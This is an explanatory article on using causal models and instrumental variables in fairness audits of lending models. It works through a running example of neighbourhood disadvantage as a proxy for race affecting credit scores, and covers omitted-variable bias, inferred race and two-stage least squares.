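# Instrumental variables in fairness audits: estimating the causal effect of a proxy and the assumptions this requires

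## What does a fairness auditor want to know about a proxy?

A fairness audit examines a decision system, such as a bank's model for scoring loan applications, for signs that some people fare worse because of a characteristic that should not affect decisions, such as race or sex. The literature calls this characteristic a protected attribute. Leaving it out of the model is not enough, because other variables can still reflect it. A proxy is a variable, such as an address or a first name, that the protected attribute influences and that, in the auditor's judgement, should not affect the decision. A proxy can still affect the decision directly, if the system uses it as an input, or indirectly, if it has already changed another input, as when living in a poor neighbourhood lowers a person's credit score.

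To assess the second route, an auditor has to measure a causal effect, such as the effect of neighbourhood on credit score, in a population where the protected attribute influences both. Economists developed the method of instrumental variables for problems like this. It requires finding something that shifts the proxy and has no other connection with the credit score. Most of the difficulty is in establishing that there is no other connection.

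Auditors also use "proxy" to mean an estimate of a person's race, based on their name and address, when nobody recorded their race. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) is about that practice, which raises separate problems.

### What lenders do about proxies

US lenders have dealt with proxies for decades, mostly by looking for correlated inputs and deleting them. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about this practice. Reviewers search a model's inputs for any that are "highly correlated with a prohibited basis". Many institutions keep colour-coded lists in which red variables may not enter a model, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a defensible relationship to credit. When a finished model still produces troubling gaps between groups, most interviewees said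 the remedy was to drop one input at a time and retrain.

Deleting a proxy can make a model less accurate. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) gives an example from Californian census data, where the task was to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. (Sharma works at Upstart, a lending company that funded the research and has patents pending on the methods.) The paper identified educational attainment as a proxy for one racial category, because that category made up at least 29 per cent of people without a high-school diploma but only about 12 per cent of everyone. Removing the variable lowered the model's AUC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases, from 0.896 to 0.887. The paper classifies a variable as a proxy by how well it reveals group membership, regardless of whether it influences the model's other inputs.

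Enforcement can also end with a company deleting a variable. A press release from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), describes a case against Earnest Operations, whose model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's school. The office alleged that this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and the company agreed to stop using it. But former students of schools with high default rates may also earn less. If they do, a model that also uses income could still put them at a disadvantage after the default rate is removed.

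### One case, drawn as a graph

Most of what follows uses one example. Let $A$ be membership in a racial group, coded 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. The proxy $P$ is the disadvantage of the applicant's neighbourhood on some index. The applicant's credit score $X$ is a feature, meaning any input to the system other than the proxy. The predictor $R$ is the lender's own score, which decides the loan. The example is simplified but plausible. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) describes zip code as a strong proxy for race, and credit scores also correlate with race.

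The credit score does not count as a proxy, because nobody has decided to treat it as one. Sharma notes that credit scores clearly differ between demographic groups, but that practitioners have agreed to accept them. More generally, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), whose paper *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* supplies the model used here, say that a proxy is just a consequence of $A$ that someone chooses to label as a proxy. In practice they mean something observable that correlates strongly with $A$ and that, in their view, should not affect the prediction. Applying the label is a moral or legal judgement that cannot be derived from a statistic.

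The model itself is a causal graph, a drawing in which each variable is a point and each arrow runs from a cause to something it directly influences. Here the arrows are $A \to P$, $A \to X$, $P \to X$, $P \to R$ and $X \to R$. Behind every point that has an incoming arrow stands a structural equation, a recipe that produces the variable from its causes. Kilbertus and colleagues work through the simplest version, in which all the recipes are linear:

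$$P = \alpha_P A + N_P$$

$$X = \alpha_X A + \beta P + N_X$$

$$R = \lambda_P P + \lambda_X X$$

The terms $N_P$ and $N_X$ stand for everything else that affects neighbourhood and credit score, and the model assumes that $N_P$, $N_X$ and $A$ are independent of one another. The $\alpha$'s measure the effects of group membership, and the $\lambda$'s are weights that the lender chooses. The main quantity of interest is the proxy effect $\beta$, which is the change in the feature caused by a one-unit change in the proxy.

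Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha_P = 2$, $\alpha_X = -30$ and $\beta = -10$. Members of the group live, on average, in neighbourhoods two steps higher on the disadvantage index, and each step lowers the credit score by 10 points. Group membership lowers it by another 30 points through routes that bypass the neighbourhood, perhaps lower pay or less inherited wealth. The average gap in credit scores between the groups is therefore 50 points, 20 of which come through the neighbourhood. In this graph, $A$ is a confounder of $P$ and $X$, meaning a common cause of both.

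A graph like this encodes strong assumptions. As Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) point out in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, the assumptions are in the missing arrows, each of which rules out an influence, while an arrow that is present only allows for an influence, which may be zero. This graph has no arrow from $X$ back to $P$, so it assumes that credit scores do not affect where people live. That is open to doubt, since landlords sometimes turn people down after a credit check. The graph also assumes that family wealth does not affect both neighbourhood and credit score within each group.

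Kilbertus and colleagues concede that their framework depends on a valid graph, and the difficulty of constructing one seems to put people off. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) cites a review of 414 articles, none of which applied counterfactual fairness, a related causal criterion, to real credit data. The reason given was that the graph is hard to specify in practice.

### Proxy discrimination and its removal

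The definition of proxy discrimination depends on the concept of an intervention. To intervene on $P$, written $do(P = p)$, is to set the proxy to the value $p$ from outside while everything that is not a consequence of it stays the same. This erases the arrows into $P$ in the drawing and replaces the first equation with $P = p$, leaving the other two unchanged. For example, if an authority could give every applicant a neighbourhood of disadvantage 3, whatever their group, group membership and $N_X$ would stay the same, but credit scores would shift by however much neighbourhoods affect them. This differs from selecting applicants who already live in such neighbourhoods, because those applicants also differ from the rest in group membership.

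A predictor exhibits no proxy discrimination based on $P$, by the paper's definition, if for all values $p$ and $p'$

$$\Pr(R \mid do(P = p)) = \Pr(R \mid do(P = p')).$$

The distribution of lending scores has to be the same whether every applicant is placed in a neighbourhood of disadvantage 3 or every applicant in one of disadvantage 8. The intervention is on the proxy, neighbourhood disadvantage, rather than on race, partly because people do change address, whereas it is hard to say what changing a person's race would mean.

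To see when a linear predictor passes, set $P = p$ and substitute the equation for $X$ into the one for $R$:

$$R = \lambda_P\, p + \lambda_X(\alpha_X A + \beta p + N_X) = (\lambda_P + \lambda_X \beta)\, p + \lambda_X(\alpha_X A + N_X).$$

The last term does not involve $p$, and neither $A$ nor $N_X$ is a consequence of the neighbourhood, so the intervention leaves that term's distribution alone. All that $p$ can do is slide the whole distribution up or down, by $\lambda_P + \lambda_X\beta$ per unit. The distribution stays put for every $p$ exactly when that coefficient is zero:

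$$\lambda_P = -\lambda_X \beta.$$

Putting this back into the predictor gives

$$R = \lambda_X (X - \beta P),$$

with $\lambda_X$ still free, so that the lender can tune it to predict repayment as well as the constraint allows.

In the running example, with $\lambda_X = 1$, the corrected predictor is $R = X + 10P$. The lender adds ten points for each step of neighbourhood disadvantage to offset the ten points that each step takes off the credit score. Suppose two applicants from outside the group differ only in where they live. One is at disadvantage 3 with a credit score of 670, and the other is at disadvantage 5 with a credit score of 650. Both get a lending score of 700.

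The correction removes the 20 points of the 50-point gap that ran through the neighbourhood and leaves the other 30, so the groups remain unequal. This is by design and reflects what Kilbertus and colleagues call the benevolent viewpoint, from which any influence of $A$ on the decision is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. They also describe a sceptical viewpoint, from which every influence of $A$ is suspect unless it passes through a variable that someone has accepted as legitimate. Their example of such a variable is department choice in a well-known dispute over admissions at Berkeley, where women had applied to more competitive departments than men. An auditor who takes the sceptical viewpoint will not be satisfied with $X + 10P$.

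The linearity matters less than it might seem. The paper shows that if $P$ enters $X$ as an added linear term, any function of the corrected feature, however complicated, is free of proxy discrimination. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021), a doctoral thesis, covers the same model in more detail. It adds that if the proxy multiplies the rest of the expression by a non-zero factor, one can divide by that factor rather than subtract. For more complicated formulas, such as the sine of an exponential in which the proxy multiplies another feature, there may be nothing sensible to subtract or divide by.

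### Why deleting the proxy can fail

The usual remedy is for the lender to delete the neighbourhood from the inputs, which sets $\lambda_P = 0$. The coefficient on $p$ then becomes $\lambda_X\beta$, which is $-10$ in the running case. An applicant still loses ten points for each step up the disadvantage index, because the credit score already includes that loss.

Kilbertus and colleagues prove that deleting the proxy works in one situation. If no chain of arrows leads from the proxy to any feature, then $\beta = 0$, there is no effect to cancel, and a predictor that ignores the proxy exhibits no proxy discrimination. By this definition, whether the standard practice in lending works depends on whether $P$ affects $X$, which the standard reviews do not check. A correlation between neighbourhood and race shows that $P$ carries information about $A$, but not whether $P$ affects $X$.

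The corrected predictor is also awkward to defend, because it needs the neighbourhood as an input. A variable from the red list would have to go back into the model, with a weight chosen to undo its own influence, and a reviewer checking the list of inputs would most likely remove it again.

### What a query can reveal, and what it cannot

The total effect of the proxy on the lending score, $\lambda_P + \lambda_X\beta$, is the sum of two different effects. The first, $\lambda_P$, is the effect of $P$ on $R$ with $X$ held fixed. Anyone who can query the system can measure it by submitting the same application twice, with a different address but the same credit score, and comparing the outputs. Changing only the credit score gives $\lambda_X$ in the same way. For a more complicated system, the auditor would repeat this over many applications.

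The missing piece is $\beta$, and no number of queries will produce it. When an auditor types a new address into a form, the credit score in the next box does not move. It moves, if it does, over years, because people in a disadvantaged neighbourhood find worse-paid work or borrow on worse terms. (If the lender's own software computed $X$ from $P$, the auditor could simply read the code, but credit scores do not come about that way.)

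Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use separate symbols for a feature's true value in the world and the value someone plugs into the algorithm. They observe that to work out how the output responds to changed inputs, one only needs to know that the inputs cause the output, and can stay agnostic about how the real features affect each other. This makes explaining a model much easier, but the method can't answer the central question in an audit of proxies, which is how the real features affect each other. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) calls the distinction between the causal structure of a model and that of the world "crucial but easily overlooked".

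Overlooking it can reverse a verdict. Here are three predictors for the running case, each with $\lambda_X = 1$. Effects are in points of lending score per step of disadvantage.

| Predictor | Effect with credit score held fixed | Effect through credit score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R = X - 5P$ (penalises disadvantage openly) | −5 | −10 | −15 |
| $R = X$ (neighbourhood deleted) | 0 | −10 | −10 |
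| $R = X + 10P$ (corrected) | +10 | −10 | 0 |

An auditor limited to querying the predictors sees only the first column of numbers. In that column, the predictor with the neighbourhood deleted looks entirely fair, and the corrected predictor looks the least fair of the three because it responds most strongly to a change of address.

The first column corresponds to what Kilbertus and colleagues call "individual proxy discrimination", which they define by comparing cases that have the same features but different values of the proxy. In the linear model, a predictor avoids it only if $\lambda_P = 0$, whereas avoiding proxy discrimination proper requires $\lambda_P = -\lambda_X\beta$. Both conditions can hold only when $\lambda_X\beta = 0$, so if neighbourhoods do affect credit scores, a lender who uses credit scores at all cannot meet both. Which condition matters more is a question about fairness,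 but an auditor needs a value for $\beta$ to tell how far apart they are in a given case.

A rough value may not be good enough, either. If the auditor believes the proxy effect is $b$ when it is really $\beta$, the corrected predictor $\lambda_X(X - bP)$ still responds to the proxy, by $\lambda_X(\beta - b)$ per unit. If the auditor takes the effect to be $-13$ when it is $-10$, for example, the lender adds thirteen points per step of disadvantage instead of ten, and the lending score rises by three points with every step. Overestimating the size of the effect is an easy mistake to make, because group membership influences both neighbourhood and credit score and so inflates the association between them.

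Kilbertus and colleagues report no experiments and do not estimate $\beta$ for any real system. They say only that direct causal effects, such as that of $P$ on $X$, are hard to estimate and that doing so often involves instrumental variables, and they cite the economists Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger.

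## Why does the association between proxy and feature not give the effect?

In the running example, the best-fitting line of credit score against neighbourhood disadvantage has a slope 50% steeper than $\beta$. Collecting records on more people would only give a more precise estimate of this wrong value.

Working out the size of the error takes a full set of equations:

$$P = 2A + N_P, \qquad X = -20A - 10P + N_X.$$

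Half the population belongs to the group, so $A$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. $N_P$ has mean 4 and variance 1, so the average disadvantage is 4 outside the group and 6 within it. $N_X$ has mean 700. Group membership lowers the feature by 20 points through routes that bypass the neighbourhood, instead of the 30 assumed earlier, to give rounder numbers. The effect of the proxy is still $-10$, but the line fitted to the feature against the proxy has a slope of $-15$.

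### Living in a neighbourhood and being moved there

Kilbertus and colleagues describe the problem as a difference between two averages. $E[X \mid P = p]$ is the average credit score among people who live at disadvantage $p$. $E[X \mid do(P = p)]$ is what the average score would be if an authority moved everyone to disadvantage $p$.

If $N_P$ is normally distributed, about 12 per cent of people living at disadvantage 4 are members of the group, compared with about 88 per cent at disadvantage 6. The average credit score is 35.2 points lower at 6 than at 4 (622.4 against 657.6). The neighbourhoods themselves account for 20 of those points. The other 15.2 come from the larger share of members at 6, since members score 20 points lower than non-members wherever they live. If the authority moved the whole population from 4 to 6, the average would fall by only 20 points, from 650 to 630, because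 the share of members would stay the same.

(A drop of 35.2 over two steps is steeper than 15 per step. The mix of people changes fastest between the two group averages. Far out on either side, where nearly everyone belongs to one group, observed scores fall by only about 10 per step. The fitted line averages over all of this.)

### The size of the bias

The slope of a regression of $X$ on $P$ is $\mathrm{Cov}(X,P)/\mathrm{Var}(P)$. Substituting the equation for $X$ gives

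$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,P) = \mathrm{Cov}(\alpha_X A + \beta P + N_X,\; P) = \alpha_X\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,P) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(P).$$

$N_X$ drops out because it is independent of both $A$ and $N_P$, which together make up $P$. Dividing by the variance of $P$,

$$\text{slope} = \beta + \alpha_X\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,P)}{\mathrm{Var}(P)}.$$

Econometricians call the second term omitted-variable bias. The fraction in it is the slope of $A$ on $P$, the rate at which the share of group members rises with disadvantage. Here $\mathrm{Var}(A) = 1/4$, so $\mathrm{Cov}(A,P) = 2 \times 1/4 = 1/2$ and $\mathrm{Var}(P) = 4 \times 1/4 + 1 = 2$. The share of members therefore rises by 25 percentage points, on average, with each step of disadvantage, and each member scores 20 points lower. This adds $-20 \times 0.25 = -5$ to the true effect of $-10$.

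The bias can also go the other way. If membership raised credit scores by 40 points through routes other than neighbourhood, the slope would be zero and neighbourhoods would appear to do no harm.

With $A$ as the only confounder, the bias disappears when $\alpha_X = 0$ or when $A$ and $P$ are uncorrelated. Kilbertus and colleagues likewise state that the two averages coincide only if the arrow $A \to P$ or the arrow $A \to X$ is missing. One missing arrow is enough, even if all three variables are still correlated. Suppose group membership affected credit scores only through the neighbourhood. Members would still score 20 points lower on average, but the slope would be $-10$, and an auditor could learn the right correction from ordinary records. However, the assumption that a protected attribute affects the feature only through the proxy seems hard to defend for any such attribute.

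### Removing the association overshoots

An auditor who believes the slope will tell the lender to use $X + 15P$ where the correct adjustment is $X + 10P$. The result passes a natural check, because $X + 15P$ has a correlation of exactly zero with $P$. A reviewer who searches for inputs correlated with neighbourhood would find nothing to object to. Under the intervention $do(P = p)$, however,

$$X + 15P = -20A + 5p + N_X,$$

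which rises by 5 points with every step of disadvantage. The two applicants who both got 700 under the correct adjustment, one living at disadvantage 3 and the other at 5, now get 715 and 725, so the worse address is worth ten points.

Kilbertus and colleagues warn against treating such "regressed out" features as a fair version of the originals, because the aim is often to remove the influence of the proxy, and this procedure also removes some of the influence of the protected attribute. In the example, the extra 5 points per step offset part of the group's other disadvantages, so the average gap between the groups shrinks from 20 points under $X + 10P$ to 10 under $X + 15P$. Someone who looked only at that gap would call this an improvement. But the lender would be awarding the extra points by address, so people outside the group who live in poor neighbourhoods would also get them, and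 group members in better-off neighbourhoods would get fewer.

### Adjusting for the protected attribute

If $A$ is the only confounder and the records of it are correct, the auditor can estimate the effect without an instrument by comparing people within the same group. Within a group, all the variation in neighbourhood comes from $N_P$, which is independent of $N_X$, so the slope is $-10$ both among members and among everyone else. A regression of $X$ on $P$ and $A$ combines the two comparisons and gives coefficients of $-10$ for neighbourhood and $-20$ for group membership.

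Outside mortgages, US lenders mostly lack the records to do this, because the law forbids them to ask. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* bars creditors from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with some exceptions. Lenders must collect race, ethnicity and sex for many home loans, and some must collect them for the owners of small businesses. Any lender may also ask to formally test its own compliance, if it tells applicants they need not answer. The small-business exception is now narrower than first planned, and under a CFPB rule in force since 30 June 2026, lenders have until January 2028 to comply.

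Lenders also have less reason to look than they did a year ago. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule in force since 21 July, changed how the regulation treats disparate impact, meaning practices that put a group at an unjustified disadvantage whatever the lender intended. According to the bureau's page on *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test", and the Act, in the bureau's view, does not recognise liability for disparate impact. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October to restore the old protections. This was the second challenge, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

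Some states are doing the opposite. Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September saying that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has had its own disparate-impact rules since late 2025, though the Mortgage Bankers Association has challenged them (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). So in some places a lender may still need to measure the effects of its model without being allowed to ask the question that would make measurement easy.

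### Adjusting for inferred race

Auditors without the attribute usually infer it. The standard method in US lending is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. For a person with surname $s$ living in area $g$, it estimates the probability of belonging to racial group $r$ as

$$\Pr(r \mid s, g) \;\propto\; \Pr(r \mid s)\,\Pr(g \mid r),$$

where the first factor comes from census tables of surnames and the second from the group's distribution across areas. The CFPB relied on inferred race in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013, and the practice has been controversial ever since.

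Even quite accurate labels remove surprisingly little of the bias. Suppose the labels are wrong for 20 per cent of people, entirely at random. Write $A^*$ for the label. The adjusted slope on $P$ is then $\beta$ plus $\alpha_X$ times the slope of the true $A$ on $P$ with the label held fixed. With $\mathrm{Cov}(A,A^*) = 0.15$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(P,A^*) = 0.30$, that second slope is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.25 - 0.15 \times 0.30}{2 \times 0.25 - 0.30^2} = \frac{0.08}{0.41} \approx 0.195,$$

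and the adjusted estimate is $-10 - 20 \times 0.195 \approx -13.9$. Labels that are right four times out of five remove barely a fifth of the bias. The reason is that each labelled group is still a mixture. Among the people labelled as members, those who really are members tend to live in poorer neighbourhoods and to have lower scores, so part of the original problem recurs inside each group. The same calculation for other error rates gives:

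| Labels wrong | Estimated effect per step of disadvantage | Estimated effect of group membership |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10.0 | −20.0 |
| 1% | −10.4 | −18.9 |
| 5% | −11.6 | −15.1 |
| 10% | −12.6 | −11.8 |
| 20% | −13.9 | −7.3 |
| 50% (coin toss) | −15.0 | 0.0 |

As the labels get worse, the regression shifts blame from the group to the neighbourhood.

In the table, adjusting for a bad label gives a better estimate than not adjusting, as long as the label is more accurate than a coin toss. *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (Zhang and Lee, 2024) proves a general version of this for comparisons between two conditions, such as living in a poor neighbourhood or not. The adjusted estimate lies between the raw one and the truth if the confounder's influence is consistently in one direction and the errors in its measurement are unrelated to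 everything else once its true value is known. For a confounder with more than two values, the measurement must also rise with the true value in a suitably regular way. If membership lowered scores in poor neighbourhoods but raised them in rich ones, the first condition would fail and adjustment might not help. *On the Non-Monotonicity of a Non-Differentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder* (Peña, 2021) studies when it still does.

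Real errors in inferred race break the second condition. *STRATA* (2025), which proposes a new inference model for lending, cites work by Argyle and Barber showing that BISG often misclassifies members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as white. This is a problem in any audit, but especially here, because the neighbourhood is the proxy under study and the errors therefore depend on $P$ itself. People with rare surnames are an extreme case. The Census Bureau publishes figures only for surnames shared by at least 100 people, and *ℓBISG* (2026) points out that everyone else's race is guessed from geography alone. Because their inferred race is based only on where they live, it offers little help in separating the effect of race from the effect of neighbourhood.

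*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* tested the consequences on car-insurance premiums in North Carolina, where voter records supplied people's self-reported race. In its derivation, each estimated group effect is a weighted mixture of the true ones, which produces the same kind of shrinkage as in the last column of the table. In the data, the proxy's errors also varied with the racial make-up and economic conditions of a ZIP code, and they stayed correlated with the unexplained part of premiums after the usual controls. The estimated disparities were too small in some analyses and too large in others.

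Evidence from lending is similarly mixed. The paper cites two mortgage studies in which inferred race exaggerated disparities. But *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) reports a smaller gap with BISG in small-business applications to the online marketplace Lendio. The gap in approval rates was 1.4 percentage points with BISG and 2.3 when researchers inferred race from images. Race inferred from images is also a guess, so the comparison is better evidence that the two methods disagree than that BISG is wrong. All these studies measure gaps between groups, not the effect of neighbourhood, but a regression that misestimates the group's coefficient will generally misestimate the coefficient on a correlated variable too.

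Using the probability itself instead of a label could in principle solve the problem. Suppose that $b$ is the true share of members among people with a given surname in a given neighbourhood, and that surnames are linked to credit scores only through group and neighbourhood. These people's average score is then $700 - 20b - 10P$, and a regression on $b$ and $P$ together gives a coefficient on $P$ of exactly $-10$. Both assumptions are demanding. BISG's probabilities are accurate only if surname and address are unrelated within each racial group, but relatives who share a surname often live near one another. A surname may also carry information about class or how recently a family immigrated. BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation) relies on the assumption about surnames to estimate racial disparities. *ℓBISG* describes this assumption as often more plausible than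 the usual alternative, that race has no link with the outcome once name and geography are known.

An easier solution is to find the true attribute for some of the people. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples where this has worked. Meta arranged for a survey company to ask users about their race, and researchers studying tax audits matched some taxpayers to voter records. The paper combines a small labelled sample with inferred probabilities for everyone else to put upper and lower bounds on the gap between groups. These bounds are up to 5.5 times tighter than those from earlier methods. To estimate the proxy effect, an auditor could run the adjusted regression on only the labelled people. This would remove the mislabelling, but the estimate would be less precise, and people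 who answer surveys or register to vote may differ from those who don't.

### Causes that nobody recorded

Perfect records of $A$ are still not enough if something else affects both neighbourhood and credit score. Family wealth is the obvious candidate. Let $U$ be a person's family wealth relative to the average for their own group, with variance 1/2, and suppose that each unit moves the family one step down the disadvantage index and adds 4 points to the credit score directly:

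$$P = 2A - U + N'_P, \qquad X = -20A - 10P + 4U + N_X.$$

Let $N'_P$ also have variance 1/2, so that neighbourhoods vary as much as before. The raw slope is now $-16$. Adjusting for the true $A$ improves it to $-12$, but this is still biased. Within each group, people in poorer neighbourhoods also come from poorer families, so the slope still includes the effect of family poverty.

Adjustment can also make the estimate worse. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) constructs a case with two confounders in which the treatment has no effect and the raw comparison correctly shows none, because the two biases cancel. Adjusting for either confounder alone produces a spurious effect. The same can happen with credit scores. Suppose that $U$ is instead how strongly a person is drawn to an expensive city. Each unit of $U$ puts them in a neighbourhood one step more disadvantaged but raises their pay, which adds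 20 points to their credit score. The raw slope is then $-10$, which is correct only because the biases cancel. An auditor who adjusts for group membership alone gets zero and wrongly reports that neighbourhoods have no effect.

An auditor cannot detect this problem from the data alone. In the family wealth example, if all the noise is normally distributed, the same joint distribution of group, neighbourhood and credit score could come from a world in which wealth plays no part, each step of disadvantage lowers the score by 12 points, and group membership lowers it by 16. Even with perfect records of those three variables for every person in the country, the auditor could not tell which of the two worlds they came from.

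## How does an instrumental variable recover the effect?

Suppose a city holds a lottery for flats in better neighbourhoods, and winning moves a person one step down the disadvantage index. If each step of disadvantage lowers a person's credit score by 10 points, winners will end up 10 points ahead of losers. If each step lowers it by 12 points, the gap will be 12. We can distinguish these two cases if we know who won the lottery, but not from records of group, neighbourhood and credit score alone. Econometricians call a variable like the lottery result an instrument.

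### Flaxseed and pig iron

The method comes from agricultural economics. *Instrumental Variables and the Search for Identification* (Angrist and Krueger, 2001), a survey to which Kilbertus and colleagues refer their readers, traces it to a 1928 book by the economist Philip Wright. Wright wanted to know how demand for flaxseed, the source of linseed oil, responds to its price. Records of past prices and quantities do not show this, because each year's price and quantity mark the point where that year's supply and demand curves crossed. If both curves move from year to year, the points follow neither curve.

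The economist Henry Moore had already misread such points. He found that the price of pig iron rose with output and took this for a new kind of law of demand. As *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025) recounts, Wright pointed out in a 1915 review that manufacturers who doubled their output in the hope of higher prices would be disappointed.

Wright's solution in 1928 was to look for what he called "curve shifters". Yield per acre, which depends mostly on the weather, changes how much flaxseed farmers can supply but gives buyers no reason to want more or less of it at a given price. The changes in price and quantity that go with good and bad harvests therefore trace out the demand curve. Wright divided the covariance of log quantity and yield by the covariance of log price and yield. He did this with six different supply shifters and averaged the results,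 which gave a demand elasticity of −0.8, meaning that a 1 per cent price rise reduces the quantity demanded by 0.8 per cent.

Economists overlooked the idea until the 1940s. Some historians later credited it to Wright's son Sewall, a geneticist. But in *The History of IV Regression*, Stock reports that a statistical comparison of the two men's prose points strongly to the father as the author.

### Three conditions

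In the running example, let $Z$ be 1 for people who win the housing lottery and 0 for people who lose. Everyone enters, and the odds are even. The lottery replaces part of the chance variation in where people live, and family wealth $U$ still affects both neighbourhood and credit score:

$$P = 2A - U - Z + N''_P, \qquad X = -20A - 10P + 4U + N_X.$$

$N''_P$ has mean 4.5 and variance 1/4, so neighbourhoods have the same average and spread as before. The auditor has records of $Z$, $P$ and $X$, but not of $A$ or $U$. The raw slope of credit score on neighbourhood is still $-16$.

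An instrument must meet three conditions. The first, relevance, is that it shifts the proxy, so winners must live in less disadvantaged neighbourhoods than losers. The second, independence, is that it is unrelated to all other causes of the feature, as if someone had assigned it at random. Winners and losers must not differ systematically in group membership, family wealth or anything else that affects credit scores. The third, the exclusion restriction, is that it can affect the feature only through the proxy.

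Only relevance is easy to check from the records, by comparing where winners and losers live. Many texts combine the other two assumptions, independence and exclusion, into a single requirement. In the lecture notes *Instrumental Variables (Take 1)*, Angrist (2014) assumes that the instrument is uncorrelated with everything else that determines the outcome, and calls this a version of the exclusion restriction. Keeping the two assumptions separate is safer, because a fair draw guarantees independence but not exclusion. For instance, if the prize flats were also cheaper, winners could pay off their debts faster, and their scores would rise for a reason unrelated to the neighbourhood.

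### The derivation

To see what each condition contributes, start from equations that allow for violations:

$$P = \pi Z + W, \qquad X = \beta P + \delta Z + V.$$

Here $\pi$ is the effect of the instrument on the proxy, and $\delta$ is its effect on the feature by any other route. $W$ is the combined effect of everything else that affects the neighbourhood, and $V$ is the same for the credit score. In the example, $V = -20A + 4U + N_X$. Group membership and wealth appear in both $W$ and $V$.

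Take the covariance of the instrument with the feature and substitute the equation for $X$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Z,X) = \beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z,P) + \delta\,\mathrm{Var}(Z) + \mathrm{Cov}(Z,V).$$

The exclusion restriction means that $\delta = 0$, so the middle term drops out:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Z,X) = \beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z,P) + \mathrm{Cov}(Z,V).$$

Independence makes $\mathrm{Cov}(Z,V)$ zero:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Z,X) = \beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z,P).$$

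Relevance means that $\mathrm{Cov}(Z,P)$ is not zero, so it is possible to divide by it:

$$\beta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,X)}{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,P)}.$$

The covariance of $P$ and $V$, which biased the raw slope, does not appear in this calculation. The raw slope is the same formula with $P$ in place of $Z$, so ordinary regression uses the proxy as its own instrument. The proxy fails the independence condition.

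Dividing the top and bottom of the ratio by $\mathrm{Var}(Z)$ gives a more intuitive version. The numerator becomes the effect of the instrument on the feature, called the reduced form, and the denominator becomes $\pi$, its effect on the proxy, called the first stage. With a lottery, both are simple differences between averages. Winners live at an average disadvantage of 4.5 and losers at 5.5. Winners have an average credit score of 645 and losers 635. So

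$$\beta = \frac{645 - 635}{4.5 - 5.5} = \frac{10}{-1} = -10.$$

The auditor gets the right answer without knowing anyone's race or family wealth, and without even having thought of wealth as a possible confounder.

Angrist's notes describe a real lottery with the same structure. During the Vietnam War, the US government used random numbers to decide which young men were eligible for the draft. Among white men born in 1950, eligible men earned on average 436 dollars less in 1981 than ineligible men, and were 15.9 percentage points more likely to have served. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an estimate that military service reduced earnings by about 2,741 dollars a year. A direct comparison of veterans with other men would have mixed the effect of service with the effects of whatever made some men volunteer.

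The estimate in that case has a standard error of 1,324 dollars, about half its own size. Instrumental estimates are often imprecise because, as Angrist and Krueger explain, they use only part of the variation in the variable of interest. In the running example, the lottery accounts for an eighth of the variance in neighbourhood disadvantage. Suppose the auditor has records of 10,000 people and $N_X$ has a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the ratio is then about 0.45, compared with 0.15 for the raw slope. The auditor gives up precision to get an estimate centred near $-10$ instead of a tighter one around $-16$. (In any finite sample the ratio is slightly biased, and if the first stage is close to zero it can be badly misleading.)

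### Two-stage least squares

Analysts usually compute the ratio with two-stage least squares, which Theil developed in 1953. The method also works with several instruments and with covariates, which are other recorded variables that the analyst wants to hold constant.

1. Regress the proxy on the instruments and the covariates, and compute a fitted value $\hat P$ for each person.
2. Regress the feature on $\hat P$ and the same covariates. The coefficient on $\hat P$ is the estimate of $\beta$.

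With the lottery as the only instrument, the first regression gives every winner a fitted disadvantage of 4.5 and every loser 5.5. The second regression fits a line through the average scores at those two values, 645 for winners and 635 for losers, and its slope is $-10$. The fitted values vary only because of the lottery, so they are unrelated to group membership and wealth, even though the actual neighbourhoods are related to both.

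Covariates matter when the instrument is random only among similar people. Suppose half the applicants have children, and the city gives them a 3 in 4 chance of winning and everyone else a 1 in 4 chance. People with children also live one step higher on the disadvantage index, other things being equal, and score 8 points lower for reasons unrelated to neighbourhood. The lottery is still fair among people with children and among people without, so the analyst has to hold this variable constant. A common mistake is to include it in only one of the two regressions, which Angrist calls "covariate ambivalence". In this example the results are:

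| Regressions that include having children | Estimated effect per step of disadvantage |
|---|---|
| Both | −10 |
| Second only | −20 |
| First only | −14 |
| Neither | −2 |

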